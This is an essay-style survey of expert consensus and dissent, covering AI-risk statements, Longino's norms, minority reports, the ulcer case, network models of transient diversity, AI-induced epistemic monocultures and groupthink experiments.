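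The security expert Bruce Schneier signed a joint statement on AI risk, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He thought he was agreeing that AI was about as risky as pandemics and nuclear war, which he considers worth taking seriously but no cause for panic. The headlines surprised him, including one from the BBC that AI could lead to extinction, according to experts.

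Schneier's reading is rather strained, since the sentence is about "the risk of extinction from AI". But his reading shows how little a reader can infer about any one signatory. Another signatory told Fast Company, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, that the statement "sounds true" even to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or at one in two could both sign it.

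Some readers took it to mean much more. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with the risk of nuclear war. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he presented the message as the uniform view of experts who were deeply divided. He also turned a claim about priorities into one about the size of the threat. The organizers are partly to blame for this, because they described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of their press release.

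Nobody could sign against the statement, so the list of signatories doesn't show how many experts rejected it. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never heard of it, or disliked petitions. Surveys of AI researchers measure opinion better because they also reach people who disagree.

Critics asked what the signatories believed about existing AI systems. The article *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) also pointed out that the industry leaders among them were proposing regulations that would strengthen their own position. That is a reason to give the leaders' signatures less weight as evidence, but it doesn't apply to most of the academics who signed.

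### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories demand a specific policy. They call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A note above the text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

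More than 800 public figures had signed the statement when Engadget published *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. They included Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump aide Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The total later passed 70,000. Most of these people can't be experts on AI, so the total doesn't measure expert opinion. The institute said it aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. That aim is close to the stricter summative view, in which people must know that they agree.

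The signatories share a demand but may not share a reason for it. The institute's note lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. Prince Harry said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". If researchers proved that superintelligence would never kill anyone, some signatories would presumably drop the demand, while those who fear for jobs or freedom might not. This makes Lackey's worry about conflicting or different reasons a practical one.

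The Daily Beast's headline, *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, draws on a fear that appears in the note but not in the signed statement. Other outlets reported a call for a ban, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A signatory quoted in The Daily Beast said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The ban headlines are closer to the text, which calls for a prohibition, but they omit the signatories' conditions for lifting it.

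Those conditions don't specify which scientists must agree, how many of them, or whether they must believe that superintelligence will be safe or only accept it as a premise for policy. One signatory may have in mind a survey in which 95% of AI researchers say yes, and another a negotiated report from an international panel. These two signatories would lift the prohibition at different times, even though they signed the same statement.

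## The case for agreed procedures and recorded dissent

Experts who can't agree on a conclusion may still agree on how to examine the question, and on whether they have examined it properly. The geneticists of 1956 could have published their figures on radiation along with an account of who disputed the calculations and why. Several philosophers think experts should normally agree on procedure and publish any remaining disagreement. Dryzek (2006) explores a similar idea in political theory called "meta-consensus", which is agreement at one level that leaves room for disagreement at another.

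### Longino's four norms

Helen Longino has worked out in detail what a good procedure would require. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, she starts from a gap between data and hypotheses. Suppose researchers find that people with more of a certain hormone are more aggressive. This is evidence that the hormone causes aggression only if they assume that hormones control behavior. Someone who assumed that behavior controls hormones could read the same data as evidence that aggression raises the hormone level. The data can't settle which assumption to use, and Longino thinks social values often enter science through such choices.

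Researchers rarely state these assumptions because they take them for granted. Critics who don't share them can bring them into the open, as Emily Martin did when she questioned the picture of the egg as a sleeping beauty. Longino therefore proposes four norms for a scientific community. It needs recognized venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must take up criticism, so that the community's beliefs change over time in response. They must share public standards that critics can appeal to. The fourth norm is "tempered equality of intellectual authority", under which everyone is presumed to have something to contribute, but can lose equal standing by failing to engage with criticism.

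On Longino's view, scientists may keep an assumption that somebody has exposed, unless it conflicts with the agreed data or with their other assumptions and aims, but they should become less confident of it. Longino also recognizes that nobody in a field will challenge an assumption that everyone there shares, so a field can follow all four norms and still share a large mistake. Its members may even become more confident of the assumption because it has survived years of vigorous debate. Outsiders could expose it, but they may be too far away or not yet born.

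### Is a good procedure enough?

Goldman objected that the norms are either too easy or too hard to satisfy. As Miller explains it, on a permissive reading creationists could meet all four norms by setting up their own peer-reviewed journals and criticizing each other in them. On a strict reading, evolutionary biologists would fail because they don't engage with creationists.

Longino can partly answer this, because she thinks a community should be open to outside criticism, and creationists who debate only each other haven't faced any. Biologists can also say that they answered the creationists long ago and that people who keep repeating a refuted argument lose their equal standing. But somebody has to judge whether the biologists' answer was good enough, and creationists will say it wasn't. It is hard to see how anyone could decide this without looking at the fossils and the genetics, so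 the procedure alone can't settle the dispute.

It can also be difficult to decide which critics deserve a reply. *What counts as relevant criticism?*, a 2024 paper on feminist criticism of mainstream economics, points out that Longino holds two principles that seem to conflict. A community has to answer only criticism that bears on its goals, yet those goals should themselves be open to criticism. An economist could use the first principle to ignore a critic who thinks economics has the wrong goals. Anna Leuschner makes a related objection, that Longino's account is circular because communities need shared norms before they can be objective. Eigi (2019) disputes this in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*. The objection is less damaging if a community can begin with provisional standards and revise them, as Longino allows.

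Miriam Solomon and Alan Richardson object more broadly that scientists have gained knowledge without following Longino's norms, and that following them doesn't guarantee that anyone will criticize anything. A journal may welcome objections and receive none. They conclude that an account of knowledge must address the theory a community ends up with as well as how the community got there.

Borgerson (2009), *Amending and Defending Critical Contextual Empiricism*, tries to repair the norms using lessons from medical research. People who present ideas would have to disclose competing interests, and communities would have to cultivate the perspectives of those who strongly dissent. This helps with the problem of the silent critics, but it doesn't show whether the resulting theory is true. Solomon and Richardson seem right that procedure alone can't secure knowledge. But people have good reason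 to want fair trials even though a fair trial can convict an innocent person, and an outsider who can't judge the evidence may still be able to find out whether a panel answered its critics.

### Deliberative acceptance

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore apply this kind of reasoning to groups that have to reach a conclusion. They call their proposal "deliberative acceptance" and present it as a version of Gilbert's joint acceptance. Members who still disagree after deliberating let the conclusion stand because they agree that the deliberation was adequate. Miller reports that Beatty and Moore want the minority to be genuinely committed to its view.

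Imagine a panel of eleven experts asked whether a common pesticide is reducing the number of wild bees on farmland. Before reading the studies, they agree on which kinds of evidence to consider and how large a decline would matter. Eight conclude that the pesticide is to blame, because laboratory bees that eat contaminated pollen have fewer offspring. The other three, all ecologists, think the loss of wildflowers explains the decline, and point out that the laboratory bees ate far more pesticide than bees in most fields do.

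The majority can't dismiss this objection, because the ecologists know more about fields than anyone else on the panel. So the panel reanalyzes the studies using only doses measured on farms. The effect shrinks but doesn't disappear. One ecologist changes her mind, and the majority narrows its conclusion to bees that nest near treated fields.

The chair now asks two questions. The panel votes nine to two that the evidence supports the narrower conclusion. All eleven members agree that the panel examined the objections well enough for the conclusion to stand as its own. The published report gives both votes, the two ecologists' reasons, and a result that would change their minds, such as a decline in a field trial where all the bees have the same flowers.

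If the panel had needed unanimity on the conclusion, the two ecologists might have given in to pressure, or the members might have agreed on a sentence too vague for farmers to use, such as "pesticides may be one of several factors affecting bees". The two votes give readers more information than either outcome would have.

The second vote has its own problems, however. If one ecologist votes no because the panel ignored a large field study, the panel should go back and read it. But if she would vote no whatever the panel did, she has a veto, and the panel again needs unanimity, this time in the second vote. The panel would need to be able to publish without her agreement and print her complaint. The ecologists might also vote yes out of politeness, because they have to work with the other nine next year. An independent observer could make the second vote more credible by checking whether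 the panel had answered each objection. Miller remarks that it remains to be seen how realistic the proposal is.

Readers don't have to believe the panel's conclusion either. In *Political Authority and Scientific Authority*, Moore and Beatty (2012) argue that deferring to scientists means accepting their claims and acting on them, which people can do despite private doubts. A farmer could stop using the pesticide on the panel's advice while thinking the two ecologists were probably right. They think this kind of deference leaves people free to question the experts' methods without rejecting their authority. They also think people are more responsible for what they accept than for what they believe, so a farmer who refused to act could fairly be asked why.

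### Minority reports

In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) argues that scientific groups without a consensus should publish a minority report alongside the majority's, partly because the search for consensus loses information. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change prepared its Fourth Assessment Report, the scientists couldn't agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left it out. The rise they projected was well below what scientists later observed.

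Reporting only the majority's view avoids this kind of compromise, but readers still don't learn why the others disagree or how the disagreement bears on the evidence. Dang's model is the US Supreme Court, where justices publish dissenting opinions alongside the majority opinion. Justices who agree with the ruling for different legal reasons can publish concurring opinions. A panel that did the same would partly address Lackey's worry about groups whose members agree for incompatible reasons. Dissent can also improve the majority's own reasoning. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that "there is nothing better than an impressive dissent" to make the justice writing for the majority refine and clarify the opinion.

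Dang's main scientific example is the Many Smiles Collaboration, which tested whether people's facial expressions influence their emotions. It brought together 21 laboratories and just under 4,000 participants. The researchers included supporters and critics of the hypothesis, and people with no strong view. They agreed at the start that the paper would give the majority's opinion and that anyone with a substantial objection could publish it as a supplement. The paper concluded that mimicking or posing a smile could both start and amplify feelings of happiness. Nobody wrote a dissent, because the main text had room for the remaining disagreements. But members reported that the plan had made people confident that they would get credit for their work even if they ended up disagreeing. Normally, an author who rejects a paper's conclusion can only take their name off it or leave the project.

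Dang had already questioned the need for agreement in *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?* (2019), which argued that collaborators can jointly support a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons for it. Having different reasons can even help. If an epidemiologist trusts a result because of survey data and an economist trusts it because of a natural experiment, neither has to persuade the other, and the conclusion may survive if one method turns out to be flawed. The argument is plausible when the reasons are compatible, but less so when each collaborator thinks the other's method is worthless, because at most one of them can then be right about what supports the conclusion.

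The practical evidence for minority reports is limited. The National Institutes of Health allowed them at its consensus conferences, but the panels produced only three, compared with more than 160 consensus reports. Dang cites this to show that a right to dissent needn't lead to many dissents, though she concedes that dissents have become routine at the Supreme Court. The figure also means that panelists rarely used the right. Perhaps few of them held a strong minority view, since they had no career interest in the topic, or perhaps they felt pressure to agree. Either way, the figure supports Solomon and Richardson's point that a venue for criticism doesn't guarantee criticism. A panel that wants dissent may have to invite people who already disagree, as the Many Smiles Collaboration did.

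### Strategic dissenters and shared responsibility

A company could use a minority report to cast doubt on a finding that threatened its profits, and Dang regards this as perhaps the most pressing objection. Her main safeguard is to require signatures, so that readers can see who dissents and look into their interests. She also expects a group committed to the truth to filter out fringe views while it works out the best case against the majority. But she accepts that this works only if special interests haven't already captured the group. So the people who choose the members matter at least as much as the rules for publishing dissent.

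Another worry is that nobody will take responsibility for a report with two conclusions. Moore and MacKenzie (2020) argue in *Policymaking During Crises* that open disagreement makes responsibility clearer, at least for politicians. During the COVID-19 pandemic the British government repeatedly said it was "following the science", but at first kept the membership of its main scientific advisory group secret. Ministers would have found it harder to present a political choice as a scientific result if they had published the experts' disagreements, for instance about how to model the effect of face masks.

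Moore and MacKenzie would rather have panels publish carefully written minority statements than their full deliberations, because experts who expect the public to read every remark may stop speaking honestly. They also suggest that panels vote. When expert committees at the National Institutes of Health voted on whether substances could reasonably be considered carcinogens, the votes showed that experts from different disciplines judged risk differently.

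This is a good argument against ministers who hide behind experts, but a minister who dislikes the majority's conclusion can hide behind the minority instead. Publishing the vote makes this harder, because the minister then has to explain why two experts out of eleven were more convincing than the other nine.

### How the public reacts

Experts often fear that the public will stop listening to them if they disagree openly. Dang cites Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen's *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), which found that even modest dissent among scientists reduces public support for environmental policies. If Dellsén is right that 97% agreement can be stronger evidence than 100%, people who seriously doubt a claim because of a few dissenters may be losing confidence in it when they should be gaining it.

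Moore and MacKenzie are more optimistic. They cite experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in which precise numerical estimates of uncertainty on topics such as climate change and immigration made people more aware of the uncertainty but didn't appreciably reduce their trust in the source. This is limited support for minority reports, because the experiments tested numerical uncertainty rather than disagreement among experts. People who read that a figure could be 2% too high learn that the experts know roughly how wrong they might be, but if they read that two experts reject the figure, they learn that at least one expert is mistaken.

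The two findings are compatible, since one concerns support for a policy and the other trust in a source. A reader of the bee report could trust the panel completely and still be less keen on a ban after learning that the vote was nine to two, which might be a sensible response to weaker evidence. To find out whether readers respond sensibly, researchers could give one group the panel's conclusion alone, a second the conclusion and the vote, and a third the reasons on both sides as well. They could then tell all three groups that a later study had proved the panel wrong, and measure trust again. Moore and MacKenzie predict that earlier openness makes it easier to justify a change of policy, and a test of readers' first reactions alone would miss this benefit.

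## Does early agreement lock a field into error?

A panel can publish a minority view only if somebody still holds it. After scientists wrongly agreed in the mid-1950s that acid caused stomach ulcers, hardly anyone still held the bacterial theory. If experts stop testing a theory as soon as they agree that it is false, they may never collect the evidence that would show they were wrong.

### The ulcer story

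The bacterial theory was already old by then. Two bacteriologists, Bottcher and Letulle, proposed it in 1875, around the time other researchers first blamed excess acid. Before 1900, several people reported spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans and other mammals. The acid theory had successes too, and in 1915 doctors began relieving ulcer symptoms with antacids.

In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in any of them and concluded that the bacteria earlier researchers had reported were contamination. He had used a Gram stain, which shows the ulcer bacterium poorly. A silver stain would have shown it, but pathologists used silver mainly on nerve tissue, so Palmer had no particular reason to try it.

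The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. By 1978 gastroenterologists were openly reporting that acid-reducing treatments controlled ulcers without curing them. The next year the pathologist Robin Warren used a silver stain and saw the bacteria in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall grew so frustrated with the skeptics that he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers replicated their work, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

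Marshall and several coauthors later wrote that Palmer had closed the subject "as if frozen in ice", and many philosophers have used the story as an example of premature consensus. But Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann argued in 2021, after examining the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's paper, that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory when it appeared. If they are right, the field did give up on a true theory too early, but Palmer's study didn't cause this. Other influences that Miller lists, such as physiologists' belief that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, would matter more.

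### Two treatments and a network of doctors

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story to illustrate a model of how a community learns which of two treatments is better. Unlike Kitcher's chemists, who know how promising their methods are, Zollman's doctors have to find out how well each treatment works by using it on patients. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the version he published in 2007.

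The doctors know that the established treatment, A, cures 50% of patients. The new treatment, B, cures 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment that doctor favors. The doctors then revise their confidence using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

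They revise it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. When a doctor learns that B cured s patients out of n, the odds that B is better change by a factor of

(0.501 ÷ 0.499)^(2s − n)

Suppose a doctor is 52% confident that B is the better treatment and then sees it cure only 480 of 1,000 patients. The exponent is −40, so the odds fall by about 15%. The doctor's confidence drops to 48%, and the doctor switches to A. Although B is in fact better, it will do this badly by chance about one time in ten.

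A doctor who uses A learns nothing new, because everyone already knows its cure rate. If all doctors switch to A, nobody collects more evidence about B, and the mistake becomes permanent. But as long as somebody keeps using B, evidence in its favor will tend to accumulate.

The connections between doctors therefore matter. In a full network, where every doctor sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck can turn the whole community against B at once. In a ring, where each doctor sees the results of only two neighbors, the same bad luck affects only three people. Doctors on the far side of the ring may keep using B, and their better results gradually spread. Zollman compared rings and full networks of three to ten doctors, as well as every possible network of six. He found that communities with fewer connections were more likely to settle on B but took longer. He called this a "robust trade-off"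 between reliability and speed.

### Why stubbornness can help, up to a point

In a later version of the model, from 2010, the doctors don't know either cure rate. Each starts with an estimate for each treatment, as if they had already seen some successes and failures. An open-minded doctor might start as if B had succeeded twice and failed twice. If B then cures 480 patients out of 1,000, this doctor's estimate drops from 50% to 48%. A stubborn doctor who starts as if B had succeeded 3,000 times and failed 3,000 times would lower the estimate only to 49.7%.

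Stubborn doctors therefore keep using B through a run of bad luck, even in a full network. When Zollman made his simulated doctors stubborn enough, the full network became more accurate than the ring, because its doctors had all the available evidence and were less likely to overreact to it.

The ring did worse than before, because stubborn people who hear from only two neighbors see too little evidence to change their minds. Many of these communities still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as a failure. He concluded that a field needs transient diversity, meaning that its members test all the rival options long enough to judge them and then agree. Ulcer researchers might have done better if fewer of them had heard of Palmer's study or if more of them had refused to believe it, but if both had happened, they might still disagree about whether acid causes ulcers.

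### How easily the advantage disappears

Zollman had written that the ring would beat the full network at any setting of the model. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by running the simulation at least 10,000 times at each of many settings. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when B cured 51% of patients, and it disappeared once B cured 52.5%. The full network never did better than the ring, so the ring might still have an advantage at every setting, even where it was too small to detect, but the ring was always slower.

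Larger communities also gain less from a sparse network. With 100 doctors and the original cure rates, the full network settled on the better treatment 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. But the full network took an average of 20 rounds, or 2 million patients, while the ring took 1,977 rounds, or nearly 200 million patients.

Limiting communication improves accuracy only when evidence is scarce, whether because there are few researchers, because they collect little data at a time, or because the options are very hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues remark that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They would prefer that researchers keep exploring both options, or require more data before abandoning one.

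When two treatments are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one also does little harm. In Zollman's original model, a community that wrongly settles on A loses one cure per 1,000 patients. An ordinary clinical trial would need roughly 4 million patients in each group to detect that difference reliably.

In the ulcer case, by contrast, a modest trial should have shown the difference, however closely connected the researchers were, because antibiotics could cure patients whose symptoms returned whenever they stopped taking antacids. But hardly anyone ran such a trial. In the model, this almost never happens with ten doctors, because their starting beliefs are random and the chance that all ten begin by favoring A is less than one in a thousand. Real doctors learn from the same textbooks, so they can easily all start out favoring the worse treatment. If they do, changing who talks to whom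 won't help, and somebody has to try the treatment that everyone expects to fail.

### Is transient diversity a general rule?

In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Pérez Velilla and Werling (2024) argue that Zollman's result is one case of a much wider pattern. They review several kinds of model, including models of company learning and biological evolution, and conclude that anything that prolongs transient diversity leads a group to a better final solution but makes it slower to get there. In James March's model of a company, for example, the company learned more when new employees were slower to adopt its beliefs. In another model, people found better solutions when they made errors in copying each other.

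Many of these models use a rugged landscape, as Alexander and colleagues did. People who make one small improvement at a time can get stuck on a low hill, and if everyone quickly copies the best solution so far, they all get stuck on the same one.

Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that the principle has limits. It doesn't apply to problems that one person can solve by trial and error, since the group then only needs to spread the answer. It also assumes that people want the same thing and agree on which solutions are better. Scientists often disagree about which ones are better, so maintaining diversity for longer might only prolong the argument.

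A field may also need some diversity permanently if the right answer keeps changing. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil's *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2024) modeled people who learn from close contacts while conditions change. When conditions changed fast enough, networks made up only of strong links did little better than random choice in the long run, because everyone had adopted the same action and was slow to notice that it no longer worked. This seems more relevant to, say, treating infections that evolve drug resistance than to finding the cause of ulcers, which stayed the same.

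### What happens with real people

Experiments with small groups can test whether people behave like the simulated doctors. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had teams of six play a computer game in which they mixed ingredients into potions to stop a virus. Successful potions became ingredients for later ones, so an early choice could open up some possibilities and close off others. In some teams all six players saw every discovery, while other teams split into smaller groups that exchanged discoveries only occasionally.

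According to Smaldino and colleagues, none of the fully connected teams overcame the effects of their early choices, but more than half of the partly connected teams did. Their smaller groups had followed different paths and could then combine what they had found.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result in 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best spots on a map with several misleading peaks. Groups in which information spread quickly did better, although this kind of problem was supposed to favor sparse networks. In a similar experiment that Mason had worked on earlier, fully connected networks did best on problems with a single peak, while networks of mostly local connections did best on more complicated ones.

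Smaldino and colleagues explain the conflicting result by noting that Mason and Watts's players kept trying different things even when they could see what everyone else was doing. Jesse Shore and colleagues later found that players who knew what their neighbors were exploring avoided repeating it. Zollman's doctors always use the treatment that currently looks best, so they would never avoid one because their neighbors were trying it.

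This explanation is plausible, but it preserves the principle of transient diversity while weakening the advice to limit communication. If well-connected people can keep their approaches varied, they can have both diversity and quick communication. Derex and Boyd's result shows that they don't always keep them varied, particularly when a popular early discovery makes other routes harder to reach. The players in all these games also received clear scores, whereas Lykoudis couldn't convince anyone even with good results.

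Small laboratory experiments can't show what happens in a field of thousands. Zollman (2025) notes that researchers can alter the connections among five or ten people, but would struggle to do so among a thousand. He sees no simple answer to whether more connections help.

### Can a minority overturn a settled view?

Most of these models start with people who have yet to agree, but Heydari Fard (2025), in *Challenging the Consensus*, starts with a majority that has settled on a poor solution and a minority that has found a better one. Her historical example is Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, who in 1721 introduced English doctors to the Turkish practice of infecting people with material from smallpox sores to make them immune. The doctors were skeptical, so Montagu first won over other aristocratic women, partly by having her own children treated.

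The simulation has 40 people, each with four neighbors. Eight of them hold a solution worth 0.619, and the other 32 hold one worth 0.290. People judge a solution half by its real value and half by how many neighbors from their own group share it. A minority member surrounded by the majority rates the better solution at 0.31, which is half its real value with nothing added for conformity. A majority member with three like-minded neighbors rates the worse solution at 0.52, so the isolated minority member adopts the worse solution. With four allies as neighbors, the same person would rate the better solution at 0.81 and keep it.

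When Heydari Fard scattered the minority at random, the whole population adopted the better solution in 25% of runs. When she placed the minority together, the share rose to 88%, although agreement took longer. Clustering did not give a minority with a worse solution the same advantage. She concludes that breaking up groups of like-minded people can protect a bad consensus.

This is encouraging for a small laboratory with an unpopular theory, if the theory is right. But people in the simulation can see the real value of any solution they look at, and only pressure to conform holds them back, whereas ulcer researchers had to try antibiotics to learn their real value. A cluster of scientists who can't easily find out that they are wrong might do much better than the simulated minority with the worse idea.

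*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) looks instead at what people tell each other. Its simulated chemists assign a probability to both the phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory, and separately track what each theory predicts. For the first 80 rounds, burning makes a solid lighter, as the phlogiston theory predicts. After that, burning makes it heavier, as the oxygen theory predicts.

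In one simulation, four chemists saw the new evidence clearly and twenty saw only faint signs of it. When the chemists told each other which theory they favored, the twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory. They were still less certain than that when the simulation ended at round 600 if the chemists shared only what each theory predicted. From shared predictions, the chemists mainly learned to predict better, not which theory to adopt.

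The experiment shows how a few well-informed people might persuade the rest of a field, but they would spread a mistake in the same way. Someone like Palmer among the four could have turned the other twenty against the right theory. The chemists also receive evidence about both theories whatever they believe, so they can't get locked in as Zollman's doctors do. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test whether it helps to keep a theory that currently looks worse, and they suggest letting the chemists choose their own experiments next.

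### Cheaper ways to keep rivals alive

If some diversity is useful, a field has to decide how to maintain it. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) assess whether the methods that work in simulations would be practical and ethical in real life.

They start with a strategy from decision theory for someone choosing repeatedly between uncertain options, which is to use the one that looks best most of the time and occasionally try the others. A whole field could do something similar, without anyone needing to be stubborn or uninformed, by having a few laboratories work on the less promising options and report back.

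Scientists choose their own topics, so Wu and O'Connor want funding bodies to coordinate research. Funders could put most of their money into the leading approach and reserve smaller sums for others. They could give long-term grants to laboratories that keep an unpopular approach going, since a laboratory with expensive equipment can't easily switch back later. Where experts disagree about what is promising, funders could use a weighted lottery to choose among good proposals. They might also need to compensate researchers who take on projects that will probably fail.

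Funders have fewer options in medicine, because doctors should not enroll patients in a trial of a treatment they believe to be inferior. Wu and O'Connor suggest paying doctors who honestly prefer different treatments to test the ones they prefer. Lykoudis would have qualified for this funding. But if almost nobody believes in a treatment, it may be wrong to test it on patients even when the field would learn something. Laboratory and animal studies could still continue.

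They reject limiting communication as a general policy, because it slows everyone down and may do no good. But temporary isolation can help scientists check results. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce separate images of a black hole before comparing them, so that one team's mistake wouldn't influence the others. They also advise against encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes. Mild forms of both improve results in some simulations, but stronger forms split the community into camps that never agree, and nobody knows how to give scientists the right amount. Industry propagandists can also exploit a disagreement that goes on too long.

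Wu and O'Connor also recommend that companies share their research, perhaps after a delay so that they still have a reason to pay for it, and that scientific communities promote the work of marginalized scholars. Both recommendations are based on models in which information flows in only one direction. A company's researchers can read everything that universities publish while keeping their own results secret. The university researchers then have less evidence and spend longer testing poor options, and the company learns from those tests. Something similar happens when a dominant group ignores a marginalized group's work, even though the marginalized group learns from the dominant one.

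Both measures have other merits, but they spread what one group has already learned, and could even end the period of diversity sooner. Reserving money for an unpopular theory addresses the problem in the ulcer case more directly, because it pays someone to keep looking for evidence.

*Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares the effects of sparser networks, community size, stronger initial beliefs, different ways of learning and weak ties between groups. It finds that reducing connections is only one way to improve accuracy, and that gains often require a lot of extra resources. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) had suggested that partly isolated groups might offer a compromise, since each group could explore on its own and good solutions could still spread. Derex and Boyd's more successful teams had roughly this structure.

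### When everyone gets the same advice from AI

Scientists increasingly ask AI tools for advice on methods. A tool that gives everyone the same recommendation could spread one approach through a field as quickly as a full network does, even among people who never speak to each other. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that this could produce an "epistemic monoculture", in which researchers believe they are exploring widely while all relying on the same few methods.

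Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 research teams to see when this would do harm. Each team makes 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on nine others. A team developing a drug, for instance, has to choose its prediction software, its test animals and how it works with patients. The AI can advise on only ten of the choices, the computational ones. In the simplest version, it tells every team to copy the computational choices of whichever team is currently doing best.

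This advice reduced the diversity of the teams' methods by 25% on average. Moderate use of the AI improved the final results when the computational choices had little effect on the other choices. When they were closely connected, the advice did little good at best, and heavy use made the results worse. Software that works well for one team's patients may be unsuitable for another's, and a team that spends its time on bad advice explores less on its own.

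Skilled teams could lose the most from using the AI. When each team could explore 15 of the 20 choices without help, the AI often improved their early results but left them worse off in the end. If the study had stopped after the first few rounds, the AI would have looked like a success.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the AI recommended the choices of a random team from the top 10%. This preserved the benefits of the AI at higher levels of use, but only when the computational choices were largely independent of the others. Varying the advice doesn't help much if none of it suits the team that receives it. In the second, the AI recommended the one computational change that would most improve each team's work. This helped with a much wider range of problems and, when teams used the AI sparingly, kept their methods about as diverse as they would have been without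 it. Results improved further when teams focused their own efforts on the choices the AI couldn't help with.

The success of personalized advice depends on the generous assumption that the AI knows every choice a team has made and exactly what each possible change would do. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse, but real teams would also have to explain to the AI many habits and working conditions that nobody has written down. The simulated teams can also tell immediately whether a recommendation is good, so they lose only one round to bad advice, while a real team might follow it for years before noticing.

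## Does dissent improve the decisions of small groups?

Much expert advice comes from panels small enough to sit around a table, and psychologists can run experiments on groups of that size instead of simulating them. Interest in the subject owes a lot to Irving Janis, a psychologist who tried to explain political disasters such as the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In 1972 he blamed "groupthink". His definition, which the student thesis *Looking for groupthink* quotes, was "a deterioration of mental efficiency, reality testing, and moral judgment" resulting from pressure within the group. The symptoms include an illusion of invulnerability and a shared habit of explaining away warnings. (This is broader than Dellsén's sense of the word.)

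Later tests only partly support Janis. Klocke (2007) cites an analysis of historical cases in which top management teams that were more open to outside information made better decisions, and a business simulation in which more vigilant student teams did better. But in much of the research on groupthink, evidence of dissent comes from ratings people made afterward. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that those ratings may reflect people's own theories about why groups succeed or fail. Someone who knows that a decision ended badly may well remember the meeting as too agreeable. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which groups contain a dissenter.

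### Assigning someone to disagree

Many of the early experiments tested ways to create conflict on purpose. In devil's advocacy, one person criticizes a proposal, whatever they think of it. In dialectical inquiry, two subgroups argue for opposing plans based on opposing assumptions. If a company is considering a new factory, a devil's advocate would look for flaws in the plan but wouldn't need to suggest a better one. With dialectical inquiry, one subgroup might assume demand will grow and argue for building, while the other assumes demand will fall and argues for selling land. The whole group then decides which assumptions to keep.

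In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with a consensus approach, in which members talk until they agree. The groups analyzed a business case, and judges scored their assumptions and recommendations. Both methods led to better scores than consensus did, but their members were less satisfied, which is a drawback for a panel whose members have to keep working together.

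The consensus groups also seem to have gained little from meeting. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with that of its own members. Groups that used either form of conflict produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but the consensus groups did not. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers who were advancing quickly. A later review includes this study, too, among those in which structured conflict improved results.

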